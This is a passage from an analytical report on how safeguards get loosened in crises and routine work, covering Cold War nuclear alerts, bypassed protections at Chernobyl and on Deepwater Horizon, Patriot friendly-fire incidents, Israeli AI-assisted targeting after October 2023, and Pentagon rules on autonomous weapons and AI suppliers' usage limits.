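Governments can also reduce d by building forces that can survive an attack and wait for orders, the approach McNamara preferred. The National Security Archive (2019) reports that he was furious when an Air Force general defended a warning satellite because it would allow launch on warning. According to a witness, McNamara said the United States would never launch on warning while he and Kennedy were in office, even if it needed 10,000 Minuteman missiles to be sure that enough survived.

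There is no sign that anyone at SAC or CONAD compared these quantities in October 1962, and they could only have guessed at most of them. Under the rule, the limit on armed flights should clearly have been kept in 1969, since q was close to zero and the inequality has no term for Nixon's diplomatic aims. *The Madman Nuclear Alert* concludes that the alert was ineffective and dangerous.

### Testing the explanations

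The table lists the main instances of loosened safeguards. "None known" means only that no added protection appears in the accounts, which are sparse for several cases.

| Safeguard loosened | Who acted | Route | Protection added | Reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on who could order nuclear use, 1956–59 | Eisenhower | Advance plan | Conditions on use, few commanders | Narrowed in 1968 |
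| Two-centre rule at Malmstrom, 1962 | Missile wing, on SAC's instruction | Improvisation, at least in its method | Locked silo lids, disconnected charges | Probably in December 1962 |
| Ban on flying Genies, 1962 | CONAD, with the Joint Chiefs' approval | Waiver | Pins and removed cartridges, from 24 October | Yes, but new rules allowed it from 1964 |
| Spacing of armed interceptors, 1962 | ADC | Waiver | None known | Dispersal ended from 17 November |
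| Separation of bombs and bombers, 1962 | SAC, on the Joint Chiefs' orders | Alert plan | None known | Yes, after DEFCON 2 ended |
| Test missiles without warheads at Vandenberg, 1962 | SAC and Systems Command | Alert plan | None known | Agreed on 4 November |
| Ban on loading F-100s, 1962 | Kennedy, according to Norris | Waiver | None known | Unknown |
| Outside code for Minuteman, before 1977 | SAC | Never made effective | Separate enabling switch | Code required from 1977 |
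| Limit on armed B-52 flights, 1969 | Nixon | Waiver | None known | Alert ended within weeks |
| Separate storage of Soviet warheads, 1983 | Head of the Soviet Air Forces | Alert plan | None known | Alert over by 11 November |

Planned procedures explain SAC's bomber alert and the Soviet alert of 1983 well. Both followed existing arrangements and ended without a long dispute over the old rules.

Fear of losing command fits pre-delegation and SAC's resistance to an outside code for Minuteman, but it explains less than Blair's account might suggest. Most of the loosening in October 1962 came from commanders trying to make more weapons ready or to move aircraft away from likely targets, and had nothing to do with orders failing to arrive. A broader fear of losing the weapons themselves fits better. The Nautilus Institute's *NC3 and Crisis Instability* links vulnerable arsenals to higher alert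 levels, dispersal and decentralised launch authority.

Sagan's emphasis on organisations explains some details that fear cannot. ADC had complained about the Genie ban since 1957 and kept asking for looser rules after the danger had passed. Colonel Andrus was proud that his men had outwitted the Minuteman's designers. At least half of Malmstrom's ten missiles went on alert after Khrushchev had agreed to withdraw, when the military need for them was falling.

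The evidence for civil-military distrust is mixed. Distrust helps explain the long resistance to coded locks and McNamara's shock when he learned about the Minuteman codes. However, the Joint Chiefs, all military officers, imposed the Genie ban and then refused to ease it, while Kennedy, a civilian, reportedly lifted the F-100 ban himself. In these cases the sharper conflict was between those responsible for readiness and those responsible for safety, with officers on both sides.

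Most of the changes ended, but seldom because someone had reviewed the risk. Malmstrom probably regained its two-centre rule when builders finished a second centre, and Minuteman crews got a real outside code through a programme meant to save money. Later launch procedures have a similar gap. War on the Rocks points out that the American system stays ready for further strikes after a president's first launch order, and nobody resets the codes or returns the keys to their safes.

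### When leaders tightened control

Leaders sometimes acted cautiously in a crisis, which is an obvious objection to the theory that crises naturally push them towards positive control and lead them to delegate authority. Malinovsky told General Pliyev with increasing firmness not to use nuclear weapons without Moscow's permission. Norstad kept the alert in Europe discreet, although, according to Feaver and Geers, he had prior authority to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union attacked Western Europe.

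The usual reply is that practice in the field can differ from orders from the top. While Moscow was forbidding Pliyev to use nuclear weapons, Soviet troops were unloading another 44 warheads that needed no codes. *NC3 Is There a Ghost in the Machine* (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2018), citing Sagan, reports that senior leaders monitored the missiles in Turkey but not the nuclear-armed aircraft on alert there. Because leaders' attention is limited, the weapons that worry them most may get stricter control while others get less.

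This reply is persuasive for Cuba, but if tighter orders count as an exception and looser practice counts as confirmation, almost any crisis will seem to support the theory. Practice in the field can also be more cautious than the orders. In 1969 officials and officers resisted or ignored some of Nixon's instructions to raise readiness, and in 1962 two air divisions questioned the order to fly with nuclear weapons before obeying it.

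*U.S. Nuclear Command and Control for the 21st Century* (Harvey, 2020) lists assuring both positive and negative control among the functions of the American command system. Better communications can ease the trade-off between them, because a commander who can still hear from the President has less need of advance authority.

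## Bypassed interlocks and alarms in civilian industry

Armed forces seldom publish how often their crews bypass safeguards. Civilian industry has better records because official inquiries into major accidents question the people involved and insurers survey ordinary workplaces. Industrial workers silence alarms and bypass interlocks, the devices that stop a machine or process when conditions become unsafe. They usually do this to make normal work easier, not to respond to an emergency, so the comparison with nuclear alerts is only partly valid.

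### Chernobyl's disabled protections

On 26 April 1986 an explosion destroyed Unit 4 of the Chernobyl nuclear power station, in Soviet Ukraine, during a test of one of its safety features. If the plant lost its electricity supply, a turbine was supposed to keep some of the cooling pumps running as it slowed down. Engineers should have tested this before the reactor went into service in December 1983. A trial on Unit 3 in 1982 had shown that the turbine could not supply suitable power for long enough, and engineers were still working on the problem.

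That August, Soviet experts told a meeting in Vienna that the operators had caused the accident by breaking a series of rules and had disabled several protection systems. An advisory group of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found this plausible, but revised its view in the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), which also contains the findings of a Soviet commission chaired by N. A. Shteynberg. The table combines the two.

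| Protection | What the operators did | Did the rules allow it? | Effect on the explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency core cooling system | Cut it off at 2 p.m. on 25 April | Yes, with the chief engineer's approval, but the commission found that it broke another rule | None |
| Automatic shutdown if both turbines stop | Blocked it at 12.43 a.m. on 26 April | Yes, at low power | Probably delayed it by seconds |
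| Automatic shutdown if water in the steam drums falls too low | Left it at a less sensitive setting | Disputed | None |
| Turbine shutdown if steam pressure falls too low | Lowered the setting slightly | Yes | None |
| Minimum reserve of control rods in the core | Ran with the equivalent of about 8 rods instead of at least 15 | No | Probably decisive |

Operators could often disable a protection simply by connecting a wire between two accessible terminals, and the plant's procedures permitted this in some circumstances.

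In 1986 the advisory group wrote that the two-turbine shutdown would have saved the reactor. By 1992 it thought the shutdown might have destroyed the reactor slightly sooner, because shutting down had itself become dangerous. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, puts the difference at 39 seconds.

Control rods slow a reactor by absorbing neutrons. Most of Chernobyl's rods had a length of graphite below the absorbing part, and a fully raised rod left a column of water, which also absorbs neutrons, under the graphite. When a raised rod started down, the graphite pushed this water out of the bottom of the core, and the reaction there sped up before the absorbing part arrived. The operators had raised almost all the rods when one operator pressed the emergency shutdown button at 1:23:40 a.m., for reasons the commission could not establish. Power surged in the lower part of the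 core, and more water turned to steam, which in this reactor increased the power further. Nine seconds later, instruments signalled that a fuel channel had burst.

The rule about keeping some rods in the core was therefore the protection that mattered, but no automatic system enforced it. The computer that calculated the reserve was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce a figure. The operators apparently thought the rule was meant to keep power evenly spread through the core. Engineers at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania had discovered the fault in the rods in 1983, and the reactor's chief designer told the other plants that he would correct it, but never did.

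The operators still made serious mistakes. They had planned to run the test at 700 megawatts of heat, but the power fell almost to zero and they could raise it only to 200. They ran the test anyway. The commission thought the accident might not have happened at 700 megawatts, and the IAEA group called such unapproved changes the most reprehensible part of the operators' conduct.

Disconnecting the emergency cooling did no harm that night, but it shows how a permitted bypass can stay in place when it is no longer needed. Soon after the operators isolated the system for the test, the electricity controller in Kiev asked them to postpone the test. They kept the reactor running at half power and left the cooling system disconnected. It was still disconnected when the accident happened about 11 hours later.

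The Soviet account of 1986 blamed the Chernobyl operators partly for bypassing safeguards, but these bypasses were mostly permitted and had little or no effect. It also left out the fault in the control rods. Counting the disabled safeguards would have been a poor way to judge the danger there, and the first official explanation of a civilian accident can be as misleading as that of a military one.

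### Deepwater Horizon's silent alarms

On the evening of 20 April 2010, oil and gas burst from a well beneath the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig about 40 miles off Louisiana. Explosions and a fire killed 11 of the 126 people on board, and the rig sank two days later. Transocean owned the rig and BP had hired it. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking* (2011) describes two bypasses that the crew had apparently been using long before the accident.

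Michael Williams, the rig's chief electronics technician, testified that the crew routinely set some detectors to "inhibited", so that they still reported gas to the control panel but sounded no alarm. Williams said he had discovered this about a year before the accident and had complained repeatedly, the last time three days before the explosion. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Safety systems were bypassed, rig worker says* (2010), he was told that the rig's managers did not want false alarms waking people at night.

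It is unclear exactly what the setting silenced. The Los Angeles Times reported that it stopped the general alarm, which warned everyone on the rig. But the Coast Guard found that a crew member always had to sound the general alarm by hand. If so, there was no automatic general alarm to inhibit.

Transocean disputed the testimony. According to *Technician for Deepwater Horizon testifies that warning system disabled*, a news report reposted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the company produced statements from crew members who had heard alarms. It also released part of an inspection report from that April, which found no gas detectors inhibited except those being serviced. This is reasonable evidence against a permanent bypass, but it does not rule out one that the crew switched on at night. In its summary, the Coast Guard said that a number of detectors were bypassed or inoperable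 at the time of the explosions, but in its formal conclusions it said only that they "may have been".

The inhibited detectors probably made little difference that night, because the officer on watch on the bridge still received several gas alarms. Under the rig's procedures, she should have sounded the general alarm once two detectors had gone off. She did not sound it until after the explosions began, and later explained, "It was a lot to take in." Nobody had trained her to respond to gas by shutting down the engines, which could have ignited it. That would have been a hard decision even with training, because the engines powered the thrusters that held the rig above the well.

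The other bypass may have been more dangerous. A panel on the drill floor controlled the blowout preventer, the set of valves on the seabed meant to seal the well. Air pressure inside the panel kept gas away from its electrical parts. If someone opened the panel and the pressure dropped, the power cut out automatically, and the crew had to reset and restart the panel. The crew had bypassed the cut-out to avoid this. A witness had heard from a crew member that the cut-out had been off for five years and that "the entire fleet runs them in bypass".

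If gas entered the panel, it could have met a spark. The investigators could not establish what ignited the gas, so nobody knows whether this bypass caused any deaths. The evidence for how long the bypass had been in place is also second-hand. The Coast Guard attributes this testimony to the chief electrician, but its footnotes for this claim and for the inhibited alarms cite the same day's hearing, only a few pages apart, so both claims may come from Williams.

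The Marshall Islands, where the rig was registered, held its own inquiry. The Republic of the Marshall Islands Maritime Administrator's *Deepwater Horizon Marine Casualty Investigation Report* (2011) attributes the disaster to a loss of control over the well, caused by poor well engineering, departures from the approved plan for closing the well, and the crew's failure to react to repeated signs of trouble. The administrator had some interest in this conclusion, because drilling was outside its responsibility and the Coast Guard was criticising its oversight of the rig. But it was surely right that neither bypass caused the blowout, and that at most they made its consequences worse.

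### How often people defeat machine guards

Inquiries like these start from a disaster, so they cannot show how many plants run with bypassed safeguards and never have an accident. Surveys of ordinary workplaces give a better idea.

The largest study comes from Germany, where employers must insure their workers against accidents. *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (2006), by HVBG, the federation of industrial accident insurers, set out to estimate how often people tampered with machine guards and why. Researchers began the two-year project in September 2003, according to the DGUV, the federation's successor. They received 940 completed questionnaires about metalworking companies, and the insurers' technical advisers separately recorded the details of bypasses they found on site.

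The best-known result is that people had bypassed 37% of protective devices. The trade magazine Manufacturing AUTOMATION gives this figure, and the International Social Security Association (ISSA) rounds it to one-third.

A follow-up survey ran from late 2019 to summer 2022. The organisers recruited 839 people through trade fairs, seminars, journals and social media, and aimed the questions at workplace safety specialists (DGUV). According to EUROGIP's *Germany* (2022), people had tampered with the protection on more than a quarter of machines, in some cases permanently, and management mostly tolerated it. The survey also linked tampering to about 10,000 injuries a year, some fatal.

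The earlier headline figure is the share of guards that workers had defeated, while the later one is the share of machines with a defeated guard. If 100 machines had three guards each and workers had defeated 37% of the guards, the 111 defeated guards would be on at least 37 machines. So if most machines have a similar number of guards, the earlier figure implies that at least 37% of machines had a defeated guard, compared with just over a quarter in the later survey.

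The apparent improvement may only reflect who answered. The earlier study covered metalworking, while the later one covered trade and industry more broadly and relied on volunteers. Safety specialists who volunteer for a survey about tampering may work at unusually careful companies, or at companies where tampering is a problem. They also gave estimates, and workers have good reason to hide bypasses from them. The surveys are good evidence that bypassing is common, but weak evidence about whether it is declining.

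The figure of 10,000 injuries a year shows that the problem is large, but not how much more dangerous a machine becomes when someone defeats its guard. To work that out, researchers would need to know how many hours people worked on machines with and without working guards.

### Why the bypasses happen and why they stay

False alarms are the most understandable reason for silencing alarms. Suppose a rig has 300 detectors, and each gives a false alarm only once every two years. Each detector is quite reliable, but the crew would hear 150 false alarms a year, about three a week. If a dangerous gas leak happens once in ten years, only about one alarm in 1,500 is real. People who hear so many false alarms respond more slowly or stop responding, a problem known as alarm fatigue. Turning off the sound at night then seems harmless and helps the crew sleep.

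Some safeguards also get in the way of the job. The crew sometimes needed to open the blowout preventer's panel, but opening it shut the panel down. The DGUV found that some maintenance on German machines was impossible without bypassing a guard. Such designs force workers to either break the rule or leave the work undone. Manufacturing AUTOMATION argues that workers and employers defeat guards only when they have something to gain, and that asking what they gain is more useful than blaming them.

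People often bypass safeguards to maintain production. At Chernobyl, the pressure to produce weakened the water-level protection at the design stage. Shteynberg's commission explains that the designers left operators to switch its settings because an automatic version could have shut down the whole reactor during ordinary disturbances. The commission objected that designers had repeatedly chosen to keep reactors running and trusted people to do what equipment should have done.

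Once in place, a bypass can last for years, partly because restoring the safeguard takes effort and brings no visible reward. Each day without an accident also makes the bypass look safer than it is. Even if every rig had a 20% risk of an explosion each year, about one in three would go five years without one. After a while, new staff may not know that the bypassed setting was ever unusual. During an audit in September 2009, a panel in the Deepwater Horizon's drill shack was displaying faults that had disabled its fire and gas detection, and the drillers on duty were unaware of them.

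### How far the comparison with nuclear forces goes

The closest military parallels come from peacetime. According to Bruce Blair, Minuteman crews pulled the circuit breakers on alarms so that they could rest, which is almost exactly what Williams described on the rig. The missiles' launch panels needed no outside code before 1977. Like the blowout preventer's panel, they had a protection that was present for years but ineffective, and people higher up could easily have believed that it worked.

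In October 1962, by contrast, the Air Force put nuclear rockets on interceptors and airmen rewired a Minuteman control centre because they thought the Cuban missile crisis might lead to war. Most of those changes ended within weeks or months, when the alert was over or construction caught up. Factories have no similar end point, because the reason for defeating a safety guard is there every working day. ADC's requests for permanently looser rules after the crisis are closer to the industrial pattern, since the command had found the old rules a nuisance for years.

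Applying the German rates to nuclear weapons would therefore be wrong. A machine operator may save time on every part by defeating a guard, but a nuclear crew in peacetime gains much less by defeating a lock on a weapon it never fires, and it faces strict inspections. The industrial figures probably overstate how often crews bypassed such locks in peacetime, although they may be a better guide to how often crews broke irritating rules about paperwork, alarms or staying awake.

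A crisis can quickly change this calculation, because a lock or flight limit that was no hindrance the day before may now seem to keep the crew from its mission. If people bypass safeguards when they have something to gain, as the industrial evidence suggests, they should do so more often during an alert. But this is an inference from their motives. None of the surveys measured behaviour in an emergency, and the accidents do not provide that evidence either. At Chernobyl the operators were running a planned test and did not know they were in danger until the last seconds. The crew of the Deepwater Horizon did face an emergency, but the inquiries do not describe anyone loosening a safeguard in response to it. Instead, safeguards that relied on a person to act, such as the general alarm and the engine shutdown, went unused for too long.

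Industry is more informative about the condition of safeguards when an emergency begins. If people have already bypassed some of them, a commander who thinks it is safe to relax one more may have less protection left than the rules suggest. In September 1962, a month before the missile crisis, inspectors at Bunker Hill in Indiana found something wrong with every nuclear weapon they examined.

False alarms have almost opposite effects in the two settings. People on the rig had heard so many that they preferred not to hear them at all, while interceptor crews in the klaxon incident of 26 October 1962 took a false signal for a real order. During a nuclear alert, the danger that everyone believes a false alarm may be greater than the danger that routine has taught them to ignore a real one.

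## Wartime changes to the settings of automated weapons and targeting systems

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American crews operating Patriot, a largely automated air defence system, twice believed a false alarm and shot down a friendly aircraft. According to Israeli officers, the Israeli military relaxed several standards for its software-assisted bombing of Gaza after the Hamas attack of October 2023. Only the Israeli case is clearly one of wartime loosening, because the Patriot losses came mostly from how the US Army had chosen to operate the system years earlier.

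When software helps to choose targets, armed forces can loosen three safeguards. The threshold is how strong the evidence must be before the software labels something a target. The human check is what a person must verify before an attack. The rules of engagement are orders about what forces may attack, who may approve it and how much civilian harm they may risk. Loosening these rules could lead an army to kill many more civilians even if its software stayed the same.

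### Patriot's automatic mode

In Patriot's semi-automatic mode, the software tracks and classifies objects, but an operator must authorise any launch. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it. The engineering psychologist John Hawley writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and mistakes are more likely.

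Under the guidance in place when Patriot entered service in 1984, crews were not to use automatic mode. They switched to it against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, because intercepting a ballistic missile is too fast and complex for a person to control each step. Slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) list flight times of six to seven minutes for one Iraqi missile and three to four minutes for another.

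This wartime loosening of the human check was reasonable against missiles. But the Army kept relying on automatic mode after the war while reducing its crews' training and experience. Hawley warned against this in 1992 but, by his own account, had no effect. His earlier report, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), adds that tests had shown the software misclassifying aircraft. The Army neither fully fixed the fault nor taught crews about it.

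### The Tornado and the F/A-18

Early on 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado that was descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both men aboard. The battery's display had shown the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming straight at the battery. The system had sent an electronic request for identification and received no reply before the crew fired.

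The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) found problems with the Patriot system's classification criteria, the human check and the rules of engagement. The criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and were so broad that a Tornado on a normal descent met them. The inquiry thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and the Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. The rules of engagement let them fire in self-defence, and they followed those rules.

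Two means of identification also failed. The Tornado's encrypted signal was not working, probably because of a power fault that gave no warning in the cockpit. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted signal, but the battery had not loaded the codes to check it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, which may have made the codes harder to obtain.

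The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reached similar conclusions about the war as a whole. The encrypted identification system had "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises. Patriot batteries also received too little information from other air defence systems. Their largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq there were about 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile.

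Even a rare error is serious when friendly flights greatly outnumber enemy missiles. Patriot shot down two coalition aircraft in about 41,000 sorties, or one per 20,500. But American batteries carried out only 11 engagements in the war, so 18% of them were against friendly aircraft. The other nine were against ballistic missiles, none of which caused damage or loss of life to coalition forces.

One argument for firing quickly was that failing to stop a missile could kill thousands of people, while shooting down a friendly aircraft would kill fewer than ten, according to estimates in the MIT slides. This argument is much weaker for the Tornado, because the battery's crew mistook it for a missile aimed at their own radar, and such a missile would have endangered mainly the battery.

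After the Tornado shootdown, commanders kept automatic mode but had batteries put their launchers on standby, so that no launcher could fire until someone made it ready again. Hawley thinks they wanted a second human check before each shot.

Radar interference then produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. With no missile to hit, the interceptor's seeker locked on to a US Navy F/A-18, and the pilot died.

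An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not stopping the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this unfair, since the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. The design of the precaution seems more to blame, because one order both readied a Patriot launcher on standby and allowed it to fire. In the nuclear alerts, by contrast, a higher DEFCON level made weapons readier without authorising anyone to use them.

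The Air Force, which had operational control of the batteries, then withdrew their authority to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get permission, so the decision effectively took Patriot out of the war. Iraq fired no more missiles that needed intercepting. In 2017 Hawley wrote that similar restrictions were still in place.

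Neither the British summary nor the Defense Science Board describes anyone relaxing a Patriot setting for the 2003 war. The broad criteria and the training were already faulty in peacetime. The missing codes are more like a safeguard that nobody had made effective. At Malmstrom in 1962, missiles also went on alert before all their equipment was ready. The deliberate changes of 2003 made the system stricter, although one order accidentally undid the standby precaution.

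The Defense Science Board proposed giving operators more control. Hawley is less hopeful, because people are bad at watching a screen for hours and then stepping in at the right moment. He writes that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". By 2017 the Army had added realistic false alarms to its training but had not made it much longer.

### Israeli targeting after 7 October 2023

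On 7 October 2023, fighters led by Hamas killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel and took roughly 250 hostages. Within hours, the Israeli military loosened its rules of engagement. The evidence for this is much stronger than the evidence for changes to its software. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley 2024, New York Times) drew on dozens of military records and interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials. Most of those interviewed spoke anonymously, but the reporters checked the orders with officers who knew their content. The table is based on this account.

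| Date | Rule on endangering civilians |
|---|---|
| Before the war | Many strikes only if officers expected no civilian harm; sometimes up to five civilians, rarely ten or more |
| 7 October, 1 p.m. | Mid-ranking officers could risk up to 20 civilians in each strike, even against the lowest-ranking fighters |
| 8 October | All strikes together could endanger up to 500 civilians a day |
| 10 October | No daily limit |
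| 5 November | Special permission needed to risk more than ten in strikes on low-ranking militants who posed no imminent threat |
| Late January 2024 | Special permission needed to risk more than ten in nearly all strikes, except on the most senior commanders |

The daily limit, which lasted two days, was the closest thing to an added protection. Military officials called it a precaution, but the legal scholar Michael Schmitt thought mid-ranking officers might read it as a quota. The military later tightened the rules amid a global outcry and a need to save ammunition, but they remained far looser than before the war.

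The military acknowledged to the Times that its rules of engagement had changed after 7 October, but said its methods had consistently complied with the law. It called the conflict unprecedented and pointed to Hamas's tunnels and practice of hiding among civilians. Eight months earlier, the military had said that its "legal practice and policy" did not change during the war. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one concerned who counts as a lawful target, not how much harm to bystanders an officer could accept.

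A limit of 20 also protects people only if officers can count them. Kingsley reports that officers often estimated the number of people in a building from mobile phone use in the surrounding district. On 16 November a strike hit a house where, according to two survivors, 52 people were sheltering and at least 42 died. The surrounding area was largely empty by then, so this method would have produced an estimate of only a few people. Human Rights Watch (2024) likewise found that four digital tools used by the Israeli military relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

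The evidence about the human check comes mostly from anonymous officers and concerns Lavender, a system for identifying suspected members of the armed groups Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. +972 Magazine's *'Lavender'* (2024) gave the first detailed description of the system, based on interviews with six unnamed intelligence officers. One of them, "B.", said he spent about 20 seconds on each low-ranking target and checked only that the target was a man.

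The Washington Post reported in December 2024 that Israeli analysts had previously needed two pieces of human-derived intelligence to confirm a suggestion from Lavender. Two people familiar with the work said the military cut this to one at the start of the war. A soldier said some poorly trained troops in the Gaza division attacked people without any confirmation. The Post also reported that vetting a target could take from three minutes to five hours.

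Kingsley's account helps explain the range. At least eight officers said verification varied from unit to unit. Some units confirmed people as militants only after overhearing them discuss their role in Hamas's military wing, while three officers said that in other units a listing in Lavender was enough. Officers were also under pressure because the air force had used up much of its vetted target list within days. One of +972's sources said he had added about 1,200 people to a tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks was falling.

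The Israeli military denies that it replaced human judgement. It says in The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces' response to claims about use of 'Lavender' AI database* (2024) that analysts must independently examine each target and that officers assess the expected civilian harm of each strike. It told the Times that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) reports a similar view from two Israeli academics, Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, who call the software's output "very preliminary" and say legal advisers and senior intelligence officers examine it afterwards.

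The Israeli military may be describing its directives correctly, and some units may have ignored them. Three news organisations heard broadly similar accounts of weaker checks, although some of the same officers may have spoken to more than one. The evidence supports the claim that part of the force loosened its checks, but it is not enough to estimate how many strikes this affected. As RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* argues, outsiders cannot fully judge the claims without access to the systems.

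The claim about the threshold has the weakest support because it comes from one anonymous officer, B. According to +972, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. B. said that on days without enough targets above the usual score, "we attacked at a lower threshold". The same officer said that the army sometimes used a broader definition of a Hamas operative, which included police and civil defence workers.

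The military says that it has no AI system that identifies militants and that Lavender is only a database for cross-referencing intelligence. That is hard to reconcile with the Post's sources, who also described a score for each person. In footage of a 2023 lecture obtained by +972, an Israeli data science commander said of a similar tool, "We rank the results and determine the threshold," and added that people made the final decisions. The military therefore probably had a threshold that it could change, but B. is the only source who says it lowered one to fill a shortage.

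If the army lowered the score at which Lavender marked someone as a target, the main evidence for the system's accuracy would no longer apply. About two weeks into the war, according to +972, staff checked several hundred of the people Lavender had picked and found that 90% were linked to Hamas. The army then approved its wide use. But the 90% figure applied to people above the score in use at the time. A lower score adds people with weaker evidence against them, so a larger share of them will be mistakes.

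### Thresholds and minutes per review

The rates in this example are invented. Suppose software scores 10,000 candidates, of whom 100 (1%) are true targets. Ten analysts each have seven hours a day to review the people it flags, or 4,200 minutes in total. At the high threshold, the software flags 63% of the true targets and 0.07% of everyone else. These shares rise to 80% and 1% at the medium threshold, and to 95% and 5% at the low one.

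| Threshold | True targets flagged | Others flagged | Share of flags that are wrong | Minutes per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 63 | 7 | 10% | 60 |
| Medium | 80 | 99 | 55% | 23 |
| Low | 95 | 495 | 84% | 7 |

Lowering the threshold from high to low finds 32 more true targets and wrongly flags 488 more people. It also weakens the human check without anyone ordering that, because analysts have about an eighth of the time to notice each mistake. Suppose they catch 90% of the mistakes when they have an hour, 70% with 23 minutes and 30% with seven. About one wrong identification a day then gets through at the high threshold, 30 at the medium and nearly 350 at the low.

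The army could prevent this by adding staff. It would need 84 analysts instead of ten to keep an hour for each review at the low threshold. Extra staff would not have given the Patriot crew more than their one minute, which depended on the speed of the supposed missile.

Shortening each review to 20 seconds would let ten analysts get through 12,600 reviews a day, more than the whole list of 10,000, so review time would no longer limit how far the threshold could fall. If analysts checked only that the target was a man, they would miss every man flagged by mistake. B. said that the most common errors of this kind happened when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or some other man.

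The number of strikes alone cannot show whether a force has loosened its safeguards, because more staff or a target list prepared before the war could produce the same pace without any change to a threshold, check or rule. In the war against Iran that began in February 2026, American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, an American targeting and command platform, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). That is about one target every 86 seconds, but twenty teams working in parallel would have had about 29 minutes for each. There is still a real danger that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate it, as critics warned at a hearing in Washington that September (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

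## Who may lift the limits on military AI in an emergency

In the United States, one senior official can waive most of the Pentagon's special review of autonomous weapons when the military need is urgent. The policy that a human must decide on any use of nuclear weapons has no such exception. Suppliers of AI models can also limit how the models are used by contract, but in 2026 the Pentagon excluded the supplier Anthropic for refusing to give up two such limits. They disagreed partly over whether officers would have had to telephone the company during a missile attack.

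### The Pentagon's waiver for urgent need

Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's main policy on weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, took effect in January 2023 and replaced one from 2012. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force, but it does not ban such weapons or require a person to approve each shot.

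Some of these weapons also need approval from three senior officials, once before formal development and again before they enter service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must agree both times. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering for the first approval and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. According to Breaking Defense, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive most of this review "in cases of urgent military need".

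Many of the weapons that must react fastest don't need the waiver. According to War on the Rocks, autonomous systems that defend bases and ships are exempt from the senior review because ordinary procedures already cover them.

There is no confirmed case of anyone using the waiver. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to go through the senior review. Breaking Defense pointed out that this could mean either that no weapon had met the conditions for review or that the Pentagon had waived the review for any that did. The statement is seven years old, so it doesn't cover the autonomous weapons that the United States has developed since.

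Human Rights Watch (2023) counts the waiver among the directive's loopholes. The waiver is more orderly than much of the loosening in October 1962, because who decides is clear in advance. But "urgent military need" could describe almost any war, and a weapon that enters service under a waiver may stay in service after the emergency. The senior review also concerns new weapons, whereas Patriot crews who switched to automatic mode in 1991 were changing how they used a weapon they already had.

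On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, which gave the Secretary of War, as the administration now calls the Secretary of Defense, 90 days to update the directive. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline. Unless a newer version has replaced it, the 2023 text and its waiver are still in force in December 2026.

### A human in the nuclear decision

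The policy on nuclear weapons is stricter. In February 2026 a senior defence official said the Pentagon still required "a human in the loop" for every decision on whether to use them, and was not considering any policy to give that decision to AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* (2026) quotes the statement and adds that Britain, France and China have made similar commitments.

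In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, Congress similarly declared that the use of AI should not compromise the principle that humans must act to carry out a president's nuclear decision. Neither the act nor the Pentagon's statement makes an exception for emergencies. However, a president could change the Pentagon's policy with an order, and Congress attached no penalty to its declaration.

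In its 2022 review of nuclear policy, the Pentagon promised to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to informing the President's decision and carrying it out. The 2026 statement also covers less, because it applies only to the decision. It would allow an AI system to choose which warnings and options the President sees. Paul Dean of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit group, told The Washington Post that the real question was how far AI would influence the human who decides.

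A requirement to keep a human in the loop can be met by someone other than the President. Under the pre-delegation that Eisenhower approved, for example, a general who had lost contact with Washington could have ordered a nuclear strike.

### Anthropic's two limits

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in 2024. By January 2026 the company's terms for Pentagon work allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) details these terms and much of the dispute that followed.

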